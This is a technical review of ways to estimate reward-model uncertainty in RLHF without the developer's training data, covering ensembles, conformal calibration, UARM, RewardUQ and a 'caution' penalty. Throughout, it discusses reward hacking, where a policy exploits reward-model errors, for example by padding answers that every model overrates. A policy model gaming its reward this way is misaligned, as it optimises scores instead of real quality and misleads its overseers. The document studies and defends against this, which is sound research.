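On RM-Bench, accuracy was 68.0 with no pairs sent to the judge. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs raised it to 81.9, while sending the same share at random raised it to 77.1 and sending every pair raised it to 88.1. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but choosing pairs by uncertainty still gave higher accuracy than choosing them at random in the same amount of time. On RewardBench, sending 24.1% of pairs by uncertainty took 540 seconds and gave an accuracy of 90.6, while sending 42.5% at random took 541 seconds and gave 89.1.

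The gains in policy training were smaller. Xu and colleagues trained policies on about 20,000 prompts with four responses each. Their algorithm rewards a response for how much better it is than the other three, so it can use preference scores directly. On Arena-Hard, the starting model scored 24.5, and training without the judge raised the score to 28.1. Sending the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs to the judge gave 29.8, while sending a similar number of random pairs gave 28.5. Sending a random 6.4% gave 26.5, which is worse than training without the judge. Since the judge is more accurate than the reward model, that drop is probably due to chance, and differences of one or two points may be too.

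A team could train this model itself because HelpSteer2-Preference is public. But the uncertainty estimates would then apply to the team's own model, not the third-party one. Replacing the third-party model might also reduce accuracy. Even with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair, the RewardBench score was 92.3, below the 93.4 that Skywork's 4-billion-parameter V2 model gets on its own.

### Ensembles of retrained models

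An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same task with different random starting points or different samples of the data. The members should give similar scores where the training pairs largely determine the reward. Elsewhere their scores may differ, and the spread is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

The members have to be trained on the data because their agreement is informative only if each one fits it. A user could make ten variants of a downloaded model by adding random noise to its weights, but some of them might contradict the training labels, and the user could not tell which ones to discard. (Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, produces variants of a frozen model in a similar way.)

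The spread also has to be measured correctly. Here are invented scores from three members for two responses to one prompt:

| Member | Response A | Response B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −2.0 | −2.9 | 0.9 |

The three members' scores for response A range over more than 7 points, but all three score it higher than B by almost the same amount. To address this, *RewardUQ* adds a loss term that keeps every member's scores centered near zero. Another solution is to measure the spread of the score differences.

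Early results with language models were discouraging. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) trained ensembles of reward models on human comparisons of summaries. Each member had its own randomly initialized final layer, and a coin flip decided whether it trained on a given comparison with double weight or not at all. The paper first used the uncertainty estimates for active learning, in which the program chooses which examples people label next. With 4,096 labels, choosing the examples on which the members disagreed most was no better than choosing at random.

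Gleave and Irving then checked the estimates directly. They trained one model on all the human labels and used it to generate the labels for the ensemble, so they knew the correct probability for every pair. The rank correlation between disagreement and actual error was 0.25 with 3 members and reached at most 0.36 with 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement explains only about 13% of the variation in error. They suspect the members were too similar because all started from the same pre-trained language model, and suggest pre-training several models separately. The experiments covered one task and used models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to current reward models.

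In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues studied ensembles whose members were pre-trained separately, and concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, optimization could still exploit all the members at once. If every member overrates long answers, for example, the spread of their scores stays small while the policy learns to pad its answers.

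Later studies report better results for ensembles, though they test different things. In Yang and colleagues' best-of-N experiment, averaging an ensemble's scores did significantly better than using a single reward model, and adding Laplace-LoRA to each member helped further. They also report that, in another group's 2024 experiments, LoRA ensembles worked about as well as full ones in best-of-N sampling, while ensembles that varied only the last layer helped little. In the 2026 *RewardUQ* comparison, no method was best in every setting. Ensembles of small heads on a frozen backbone did much better with a backbone from a Skywork reward model than with one from a general-purpose Qwen model. Feature quality may therefore explain why some head ensembles do better than others.

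### Disagreement among public reward models

A team that cannot retrain a reward model could download several public ones and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This needs no training data. It also has an advantage over the ensembles that Gleave and Irving trained, because models built on Llama, Qwen and InternLM start from separately pre-trained networks.

But many public models are not fully independent of each other. For example, most of the leaders on the original RewardBench resemble Skywork's 2024 models in base model or training data. Models that share a base model or training pairs can make the same mistakes, and measuring disagreement between them does not reveal those mistakes.

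The spread of the models' scores can understate their real error when the models share errors. If each model's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the expected variance among their scores is 1 − ρ. The spread matches the real error when the errors are independent, but at ρ = 0.8 the variance is only 0.2, so a typical error of 1 appears as a spread of about 0.45. Adding more models with the same correlation makes the measured spread less noisy but doesn't reveal the shared error.

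Reward models can also disagree for reasons other than a lack of data. One developer may have favored short answers and another thorough ones, or one model may be worse. Because the models use different scales, a gap of 2 points may be large for one and trivial for another. The team should therefore compare rankings, or divide each model's score gaps by their typical size on the team's own prompts.

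No published study appears to have measured how well disagreement among public reward models predicts their errors. A team can check this by labeling a few hundred pairs and comparing the models' accuracy where they agree with their accuracy where they disagree. If accuracy is much lower where they disagree, disagreement is an inexpensive way to choose which pairs to send to people or to a stronger judge. The team should use models with different base models and, as far as it can tell, different training data.

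Agreement among the reward models is much less reliable during reinforcement learning. If the team optimizes against the average score, or even the lowest one, the policy gains most from responses that all the models overrate, and measuring disagreement cannot detect those errors.

### Models trained to output a variance

Some developers build an uncertainty estimate into the reward model itself. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, describe URM, whose head outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each of several qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. It learns from ratings instead of preference pairs. For a rating R, the loss is, apart from a constant,

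log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²)

A small s makes the second term large when the prediction is wrong, and a large s makes the first term large. The loss is lowest when s matches the typical distance between the ratings and the prediction. If half the ratings for a kind of response are 2 and half are 4, the best values are μ = 3 and s = 1.

The variance s² thus measures disagreement among ratings, not epistemic uncertainty. For a response unlike any in the training set, s is an extrapolation, just as μ is. Lou and colleagues found larger variances on unfamiliar inputs, but those inputs were arithmetic problems, which is a narrow test. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they train three URMs with different random seeds and take the largest gap between their scores. This is another ensemble, so it also needs the training data.

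The estimates helped in policy training. With PPO, the policy beat its starting model in 60.2% of comparisons without a penalty for uncertain responses, and significantly more often with one. In another experiment, the policy generated its own preference pairs for DPO. Training on all the pairs made the policy worse, but it improved when Lou and colleagues kept only the half with lower uncertainty.

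URM's high benchmark score and its uncertainty results come from different versions of the model. The version trained with the loss above scored 91.7 on RewardBench, and Lou and colleagues used it for the uncertainty experiments because its variances were better. The version that scored 92.9, against 92.5 for the Skywork model it started from, was trained with a different loss. Part of URM was trained on Skywork's 80,000 public pairs, in which Lambert found RewardBench prompts, so small differences on that benchmark mean little.

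URM started from the published weights of Skywork's 2024 model and was trained further on HelpSteer2, a public dataset. Anyone could do the same with a downloaded model, but the new variance estimates would reflect how HelpSteer2's ratings vary and would not show where the original developer's training pairs were scarce.

Ratings are rarer than preference pairs, and *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) proposes PURM, a reward model that learns a distribution of rewards from pairs alone. PURM derives its uncertainty from the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures the overlap between two distributions and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. The paper reports that policies improved for longer before their quality fell when trained with PURM than with an ordinary reward model. It also claims that PURM detects out-of-distribution inputs better than earlier methods.

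However, preference labels contain limited information about variance. If the rewards are normally distributed, a gap of 0.5 with no spread predicts that the better response wins 62% of the time. A gap of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 2 predicts almost the same win rate. The label on a single pair cannot distinguish these cases, so PURM has to rely on patterns across many pairs.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that does part of its learning when it is used. The model infers a distribution of rewards from a few demonstrations of what the user wants. The user therefore knows some of the data behind the estimate, but the developer still has to train the model to work this way.

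Only the developer who trains a reward model can build it with these designs. If the developer publishes the trained model, anyone can get its uncertainty estimates without the training set. Users would still have to test the estimates on new examples, because the same training produced both the scores and the estimates.

### Access that each method needs

| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate | Access needed |
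|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | Feature differences, summed over the training pairs | Weights and the text of the pairs, or weights and H |
| Laplace-LoRA | Curvature of the loss over the training pairs | Weights, including the LoRA corrections, and the pairs |
| Last-layer estimate used in AdvPO | Features of every training response, summed | Weights and the training responses, or weights, M and b |
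| Distance-aware preference model (SNGP) | Random features, summed over the training pairs | The pairs and control of training |
| Retrained ensemble | Spread among models trained on the data | The pairs and enough computing power to train each member |
| Several public reward models | Disagreement among the models | Weights or an interface for each model |
| URM or PURM, building one | Variance learned in training | Ratings or pairs, and control of training |
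| URM or PURM, using a published one | The model's own output | Weights |
| Sending uncertain pairs to a judge | Any of the estimates above | Whatever that estimate needs, and a stronger judge |

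## RewardUQ and the use of substitute preference data

A user who lacks a reward model's training pairs can still train a new head on its backbone, using public preference pairs as a substitute. Methods such as the Bayesian linear head can then compute the new head's uncertainty from those pairs. *RewardUQ*, a February 2026 paper from ETH Zurich, did this with Skywork-Reward-V2 models, whose 26 million training pairs are unpublished. The paper was meant to compare uncertainty methods, but its results are also useful to people who lack the original training data.

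### Four methods and three training sets

| Method | What training changes | Source of the uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | One linear head on a frozen backbone | The matrix H, summed over the training pairs |
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks on a frozen backbone | Spread of the 20 scores |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 sets of LoRA corrections, each with its own head | Spread of the 8 scores |
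| DPO with dropout | The language model itself | Spread of the scores under 20 random dropout patterns |

The last method has no reward head. It scores a response by how much more likely the response is under the DPO-trained model than under the same model before DPO training.

RewardUQ trained each method on UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork's corrected 2024 set (77,000) and the preference set for the Tulu 3 8B model (273,000). It started from either general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The LoRA and dropout methods need more computation, so they were limited to models with at most 4 billion parameters. RewardUQ tuned the settings on UltraFeedback only and tested everything on RewardBench.

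### Counting confident mistakes

Each method gives a response a score r and an uncertainty u, which *RewardUQ* turns into an interval from r − βu to r + βu. The scaling factor β is 2 for the head ensemble and the dropout method, and 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap.

Suppose β is 2, response A scores 2.0 with uncertainty u = 0.3, and response B scores 0.9 with u = 0.2. A's interval runs from 1.4 to 2.6 and B's from 0.5 to 1.3. The intervals don't overlap, so the prediction that A is better is confident. If B's uncertainty were 0.3, its interval would reach 1.5 and overlap A's, and the prediction would be unconfident.

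The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong. The ranking score combines them:

ranking score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident ones among them. Here are four invented models, each tested on 100 pairs:

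| Model | Right | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 5 | 0.46 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 15 | 0.42 |
| C, always confident | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0.40 |
| D, always confident | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0.62 |

Model A beats B and C because its uncertainty is high on 15 of its 20 mistakes. But D gives no information about uncertainty and still has the best score, so a high ranking score can come from accuracy alone.

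*RewardUQ* also measures calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It groups pairs by the predicted probability that one response beats the other. If the predictions in a group average 0.8 and that response wins 70% of the time, the group's error is 0.1. The expected calibration error is the average of these errors, weighted by group size. A similar measure for the upper and lower bounds on the probabilities counts only violations, such as an upper bound of 0.75 for responses that win 80% of the time. Very wide intervals would score perfectly on this measure, so the researchers used calibration to rule out bad settings and then picked the settings with the highest ranking score.

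The overlap test is too strict for responses that have a lot in common. Suppose two answers are both 10 units long, and the head's weight for length has an uncertainty of 0.1. This uncertainty widens the intervals for both scores, but it cannot affect which answer scores higher, because the lengths are equal. Applying the Bayesian formula to the difference between the feature vectors, as in the previous section, avoids this problem.

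### A reward-model backbone helped more than any one method

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble scored higher on UltraFeedback, and RewardUQ doesn't recommend one method over the others. RewardUQ tuned the hyperparameters on UltraFeedback, so the Bayesian head's lead on the other two datasets may be partly because its hyperparameters transferred better.

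The starting model mattered more. With a general-purpose Qwen3 backbone, the two frozen-backbone methods did worse than the LoRA ensemble and the dropout method, which can adapt the features to the task. With a Skywork backbone, the frozen-backbone methods improved a lot in both accuracy and confident-true rate. This is good news for users of third-party reward models, because the backbone retains much of what it learned from the developer's data, and anyone with the weights can build on that.

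Larger models brought smaller and smaller gains in ranking score, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. *RewardUQ* reports generally good calibration, with an expected calibration error below 0.10 in every configuration and an error of the bounds below 0.04, although the head ensemble's bounds got sharply worse on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

RewardUQ did not use these scores to train or select anything. It deliberately left out policy training, because the results depend on many things besides the uncertainty estimates. It is therefore unknown whether the best methods in this comparison would also best prevent reward overoptimization.

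### What the new head's uncertainty describes

The estimate measures how tightly the substitute pairs constrain the new head's weights, not how tightly Skywork's own pairs constrained those of its original head, which the frozen-backbone methods discard. The table extends the earlier worked example, with λ = 2 and every pair's weight w set to 1. Each feature matters for one kind of prompt, and the two responses in each pair differ by one unit on one feature.

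| Feature matters for | Original pairs | Substitute pairs | True uncertainty of the original head | Estimate from substitute data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 98 | 98 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Code | 98 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.71 |
| Role play | 0 | 98 | 0.71 | 0.1 |
| Legal advice | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Suppose a team keeps the original head's score and pairs it with an uncertainty estimate from the substitute data. On code, the team will doubt well-founded scores, and a penalty for uncertainty would needlessly steer the policy away from good code. On role play, the team will trust scores that are guesses. The false confidence is worse, because a policy could exploit those scores without any penalty.

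The team could use the new head's score along with its uncertainty. The low uncertainty on role play would then be correct, because the substitute pairs trained the new head on role play. The high uncertainty on code would also be correct, because the new head lacks what the original head learned about code.

With Skywork-Reward-V2, needless doubt is probably the more common error, because its training set is about 420 times the size of UltraFeedback. Role play makes up only 0.37% of that set, but this would still be about 96,000 pairs, more than all of UltraFeedback. False confidence is most likely on material that Skywork left out, such as the contested choices that its annotators discarded.

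Fitting a new head also relies on the backbone's existing features. Suppose the backbone gives the same feature vector to two medical answers that differ only in the dose. Every possible head then scores them equally, so both an ensemble of heads and the Bayesian formula give the difference zero uncertainty. More substitute data would not help, but a LoRA ensemble could in principle separate the two answers because it changes the backbone.

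### Is RewardBench a clean test?

Skywork's word-matching filter could have missed paraphrased benchmark prompts, and nobody outside Skywork can search the data to check. If the backbone had trained on some of RewardBench's questions, its features would separate right from wrong answers unusually well on that benchmark. New heads on that backbone would then look more accurate and more often confidently right, which is what *RewardUQ* found. Ordinary training on millions of good preference pairs would have the same effect and may well explain most of the improvement, but the test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

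Comparisons between methods on the same backbone are safer because every method gets the same advantage, though that advantage may not help them all equally, since the frozen-backbone methods depend most on the features. Familiar questions are also a poor test of epistemic uncertainty.

The substitute data has a similar problem. Skywork's 2025 curation started from its 2024 pairs, so the V2 backbones had probably already trained on most of the 77,000 pairs that *RewardUQ* used to fit new heads. A backbone's features usually fit the labels of pairs it has trained on better than those of new pairs, which could make the new heads too confident.

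On RewardBench, the confident-false rate also depends entirely on a small number of errors, because a head that is right on 93% of the 2,985 prompts gets only about 200 wrong. A team that wants a cleaner test can label pairs of responses that its own policy wrote after the backbone's release.

### Conformal calibration

A team with its own labels can also leave the third-party model unchanged and measure its typical errors. Conformal calibration turns those errors into prediction intervals. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that the method works with any model and needs only a held-out set of labeled examples.

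1. Compute the size of the error, |rating − prediction|, for each of the n = 99 responses.
2. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, such as 0.1.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take number (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here that is number 90.
4. If that error is 0.8, give every new response an interval of its predicted rating ± 0.8.

The method comes with a guarantee, which *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) states as

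1 − α ≤ probability that the interval contains the true rating ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The lower limit holds because, if the new response comes from the same distribution as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. The probability that it is among the 90 smallest is therefore at least 0.9. This argument does not depend on how the developer trained the model, so the guarantee holds without access to the training data. It also holds for a bad model, although the intervals will be wide. Formally, the argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new examples would not change their joint probability.

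The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and responses. With 99 ratings, the true coverage of a single calibration will usually fall between about 83% and 95%. Coverage can also vary by topic. If five-sixths of the responses are code with 99% coverage and the rest are role play with 45%, overall coverage is still 90%.

Most reward models don't predict ratings, but the method also works for preference pairs. For a pair, the error is 1 minus the Bradley-Terry probability of the label that people chose. If the calibrated threshold is 0.7, the program keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.3. It returns "A is better" when A's probability is 0.85, and "either" when it is 0.6. This requires only the two scores, so it works even if the reward model is accessible only through an interface.

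Conformal intervals also don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. An interval may be wide because people disagreed about the ratings or because the model had little relevant training data.

### Why optimization breaks the guarantee

Best-of-N sampling picks responses with high scores, and the errors in those scores are not typical. In the toy model from the first section, an interval of ±1.64 around the score covers the true quality of 90% of ordinary responses. With the same reward model and policy, it covers only 69% of best-of-16 winners and 19% of best-of-1,000 winners.

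A team that always uses best-of-16 can fix this by calibrating on the responses it selects. It would run best-of-16 on a few hundred prompts and have people rate the selected responses. Responses selected later then come from the same distribution as the calibration examples.

Reinforcement learning is harder because the policy keeps changing. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that intervals can be misleading when new examples come from another distribution. Coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. With a distance of 0.3, coverage of 90% could fall to 60%. *C-GRPO* (2026) derives a bound based on this distance for policy training. In its test, a model calibrated on school math was applied to much harder science questions,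 and coverage stayed well above the bound. A policy that learns to exploit a reward model may drift much further, and the bound is useless when the distance is large.

Another problem is that using the intervals to choose a policy makes the new policy depend on the calibration data, which invalidates the usual guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem and corrects for it by weighting each calibration example by how much more often the new policy would produce it than the old one. If the new policy writes a response three times as often, that example counts three times. The method also caps this ratio, which keeps the new policy close enough to the old one for the calibration data to remain relevant. It requires the probabilities that both policies give to a response, but not the reward model's training data. The paper's experiments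 covered medical questions and the design of biological molecules, among other tasks, but not reward overoptimization.

### UARM

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) combines a borrowed backbone with conformal calibration. The method, UARM, has a head that predicts several quantiles of a response's rating and uses the median as the score. The gaps between the quantiles make some intervals wider than others, whereas ordinary conformal calibration with a single error threshold makes them all the same width.

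Suppose the predicted quantiles at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% are 1, 2.5, 3, 3.4 and 5, which form four adjacent segments. The shortest block of two segments runs from 2.5 to 3.4, and the shortest block of three runs from 1 to 3.4. For each calibration response, UARM finds the smallest number of segments for which the shortest block contains the true rating. If three segments are enough for 90% of the calibration responses (with the same small correction for sample size as before), the interval for each new response is the shortest block of three segments from its own predicted quantiles.

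UARM then uses the widths in group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In ordinary GRPO, the policy generates several responses to a prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the response more likely. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a padded answer scores 20, a good short one scores 8, and the group's average is 9, so the good answer gets a negative advantage.

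UARM multiplies each advantage by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

The noise variance comes from the width of the response's interval, and the signal variance is the group's score variance minus the average noise variance. With a signal variance of 4, a response with a noise variance of 1 keeps 80% of its advantage, and one with a noise variance of 36 keeps 10%. Pan and colleagues divide the full width of a 90% interval by 1.64 to get the noise's standard deviation. Since they assume the noise is normally distributed, they should divide half the width by 1.64, so they overstate the noise variance by a factor of four.

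They took the backbone from a public reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, and trained new heads on three public datasets with numerical labels. They held out 20% of each training set for calibration. The table gives R², the share of variation in the labels that the predictions explain, for the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty.

| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best competing method | UARM |
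|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM's estimates clearly identified responses that it could score accurately. Its lead over the best competing method was small on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. On UltraFeedback, its average absolute error was 0.461, against 0.470 for the best competitor. The table does not report variation between runs, and none of these measures shows whether the intervals contain 90% of the true labels.

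Pan and colleagues claim in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but their experiments include no policy training. They list broader tests as future work and acknowledge that a severe distribution shift could make UARM's intervals less reliable. The interval widths, like URM's variances, are extrapolations on unfamiliar responses.

UARM needs the backbone's weights and several thousand numerical ratings, but not the backbone's original training data. Like the new heads in *RewardUQ*, it replaces the third-party score instead of estimating that score's uncertainty.

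Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) have since used UARM in policy training, comparing it with their own method, *Range-GRPO*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter math model on 1,024 labeled math prompts and 1,024 unlabeled prompts from other subjects. The model averaged 39.1 on math tests and 50.0 on the others with UARM, against 42.7 and 56.6 with their method. These results come from single runs, and the team did not test ordinary GRPO with the same reward model, so they don't show whether UARM's weighting helped.

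Their smaller experiment did make that comparison. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to pick the best of ten words, and every method used the same reward intervals. Over three runs, UARM's weighting averaged 20.4% accuracy, and ordinary GRPO with the middle of each interval as the reward averaged 24.0%. The runs varied by several points, so these results show no sign that the weighting helps. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that UARM can shrink an advantage but never change its sign, so a good response that scores below the group's average still counts as bad.

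Lee and colleagues also correct the intervals for changes in the policy, which UARM does not do. At each update they collect new responses, estimate which kinds have become more common, and give similar calibration examples more weight. In the word experiment, average coverage stayed between 92 and 95%, above the 90% target. The correction needs no new labels, but it assumes that responses with the same features keep roughly the same distribution of true rewards. This assumption would fail if the policy learned to write worse responses with the same features, and detecting the change would require new labels on its current responses.

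## Caution, a penalty learned from the policy's own responses

UARM and the other methods in the previous section need labeled examples, even if these aren't from the reward model's own training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes a method that needs no labels and aims to prevent overoptimization in best-of-N sampling. It trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the policy, then lowers the score of any response whose features the network predicts badly.

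The idea comes from "curiosity" methods in reinforcement learning, which reward an agent for reaching situations where its predictor network makes large errors, because those situations are probably new to it. Yu and colleagues call their method caution because it subtracts the prediction error from the reward instead of adding it.

### How the penalty works

1. Freeze the reward model. For a prompt x and a response y, read off the features T(x, y) that it computes at a hidden layer. The main experiments use its first 10 layers.
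2. Sample responses from the policy to a few thousand prompts.
3. Train a predictor network P on this text to minimize the average of ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖², the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual features.
4. For each new response, compute the same prediction error, α(x, y), and rank the candidates by r(x, y) − λα(x, y). The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The predictor is trained only on typical responses, so it should make larger errors on unusual ones. Yu and colleagues also rescale the scores and the errors so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on a separate set of responses.

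This example of one selection uses invented numbers and only two features. Response A is long and elaborate, and response B is short and ordinary. Prediction errors on typical responses have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and λ is 0.8.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's features | (3.0, 1.0) | (2.0, 1.0) |
| Predictor's output | (1.0, 2.0) | (1.6, 0.8) |
| Prediction error | 5.0 | 0.2 |
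| Rescaled error | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Rescaled reward score | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Score − 0.8 × error | 0.80 | 1.82 |

Plain best-of-N sampling would return A, and caution returns B. With λ below 0.375, A would still win.

The paper is inconsistent about λ, which matters to anyone trying to reproduce it. The results for λ = 1 are labeled "Caution Only", but with the formula score − λ × error, the score would still affect the ranking at λ = 1. The experiments therefore probably use (1 − λ) × score − λ × error, in which case their λ of 0.8 corresponds to a λ of 4 in the subtraction formula. The appendix also gives two values for the main setting, 0.2 in the text and 0.8 in a table. The main results are close to those listed for 0.8.

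The method takes little compute. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on at most 5,000 examples, using a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. Computing the penalty for a response takes about as much computation as scoring it. However, the user needs the reward model's weights, not just its scores.

### Policy samples as substitute data

Ideally, the predictor would train on the reward model's own training examples. Its error would then be large on text unlike those examples, which is where the scores are least reliable. Yu and colleagues use samples from the policy as a stand-in. They call reusing the reward model's training prompts the "gold standard". Even then, the responses would come from the user's policy, not from the models that wrote the original pairs.

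The stand-in works well if the reward model's developer collected preferences on responses from the same policy or a similar one, as teams that train their own reward model often do. With a third-party reward model, policy samples can cause the same false confidence and needless doubt as other substitute data. For example, the penalty on role play is small if the policy often writes it, even if the reward model never trained on any. A mathematical proof gets a large penalty if the policy rarely writes proofs, even if the reward model trained on thousands of them.

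Yu and colleagues tested only best-of-N sampling. Reinforcement learning would make it harder to choose which samples to train the predictor on. If the team trains it only once, on the starting policy's responses, the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from where it started, much as the KL penalty does. If the team keeps retraining the predictor on new responses, any trick the policy adopts soon becomes typical, and the penalty on that trick shrinks.

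### Results with up to 512 responses

The policy was Meta's small language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It wrote up to 512 responses to each question, which were scored by a reward model from OpenAssistant, a project that builds open chat assistants. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on responses to the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They tested the method on GSM8K's test questions, the harder math problems of MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. A response counted as good only if it gave the correct answer. The table shows percent accuracy at the best value of N, then at N = 512.

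| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the accuracy loss at large N and also reached a higher peak. At N = 512, it scored 9.6 points higher than the plain method. Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% improvement, but that figure is relative and compares caution's peak with the plain method's result at N = 512. They also write that accuracy rose steadily with N, but their table shows it falling by 1.5 points after the peak.

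The differences on MATH-500 are small. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 10%, the choice of questions gives each figure a margin of error of about 2.6 points. The paper's confidence intervals are narrower, but they come from three resampled runs and mainly reflect variation in the policy's responses.

The BigBench-Hard results are the most surprising, because the penalty did best when used without the reward model's score. Adding the score halved accuracy at N = 512.

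### What the penalty measures

If the prediction error tracked the reward model's error, it should have been largest where the scores were most misleading, and those scores should have had little effect on the combined ranking. On BigBench-Hard, they affected it enough that performance fell by 7.5 points. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model relies on superficial patterns when problems are much harder than those it trained on, while the penalty favors familiar-looking responses. They recommend a larger λ when the reward model is less reliable. But a user who knew how unreliable the reward model was on a given task would already have much of the information an uncertainty estimate is meant to provide.

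A simpler reading is that the penalty measures how typical a response is of the policy. Selecting typical responses can raise accuracy without any information about the reward model's mistakes. The experiments used a sampling temperature of 1.0, at which a small language model's responses sometimes go wrong partway through, and those responses probably look unusual. At N = 1 there is only one response to select, so all three methods are equivalent. The reward model's peak of 17.3% on BigBench-Hard is therefore roughly an upper limit on the policy's unaided accuracy, and the penalty alone exceeded that peak by about 5 points.

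Much of this improvement may come from formatting. The policy had instructions to put its final answer after four hash signs. In one of the paper's examples, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 is long, wrong and missing this marker, and caution moves it down to 996th place. In another, caution moves a short, correct response with the marker from 976th place to first. According to the appendix, most responses to easy problems contain the right answer, and the penalty filters out those in the wrong format. If the grading program rejects correct answers that lack the marker, a preference for the usual format raises accuracy by itself.

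The plain method's 1.7% on BigBench-Hard also suggests a formatting problem. Many of the benchmark's questions are multiple-choice or true-or-false, so guessing would score much higher. Perhaps the reward model favored long explanations in which the program could not find an answer.

Two baselines that Yu and colleagues do not report would help settle the question. The first would discard every response without the marker, then apply plain best-of-N sampling. The second would select responses using only the policy. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, by Kang, Zhao and Song, describes one such method, which chooses among responses using the policy's own output probabilities. If either baseline matched caution, the reward model's features would be contributing little.

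The paper compares the reward model's features with those of a randomly initialized network, which is the target in random network distillation, an older curiosity method. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512.

| λ | Reward model features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (score alone) | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.4 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| 0.8 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
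| 1 (penalty alone) | 79.8 | 72.9 |

The random features helped a little at N = 512, but they never raised the peak above the 78.9% that the score alone reached. Yu and colleagues conclude that the penalty depends on what the reward model has learned about the task, but the experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that trained features work better than random ones. Features from a general-purpose language model might do just as well, since they also encode format and style. If they did, the penalty could hardly be specific to this reward model's errors.

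The predictor's size also matters, and a larger predictor can lower accuracy. Two predictors with the same architecture as the reward model's layers had about half the training error of the simplified versions, but their final accuracies were 78.4% and 80.2%, against 81.3% to 82.2% for the simplified ones. A very capable predictor also predicts the features of unusual responses, so its errors no longer distinguish them from ordinary ones. The penalty thus depends partly on how weak the predictor is. A team has to choose the predictor's size, like λ, by checking results on questions with known answers, so the method needs some labels for tuning even though it needs none for training.

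### The theorem and its assumptions

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats plain best-of-N sampling in a simplified model. A two-feature version shows how the argument works. Suppose a response has an accuracy a and an amount of padding p, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (so p can be negative, for answers that are too terse). True quality is a, but the reward model's score is a + p. The predictor has trained only on responses with p = 0, and its error on a new response is |p|. With λ = 1, the corrected score is

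a + p − |p|

which equals a when p is positive and a − 2|p| when p is negative. The corrected score is never higher than the true quality, so padding can't win a response anything. With 512 candidates, plain selection gets an average true quality of about 2.2 and caution about 2.9, while the best candidate averages 3.0. Caution loses a little because it also penalizes terse answers, which the reward model did not overrate.

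In the general version, a response is a vector of d features with a normal distribution centered on zero. True quality is a linear function of the part of the vector that lies in a small subspace V. The reward model is also linear, is exactly right within V, and may be wrong in every other direction. If true quality has a standard deviation of s and the false part of the score has one of b, plain best-of-N sampling gets this share of the best available quality:

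1 / √(1 + b²/s²)

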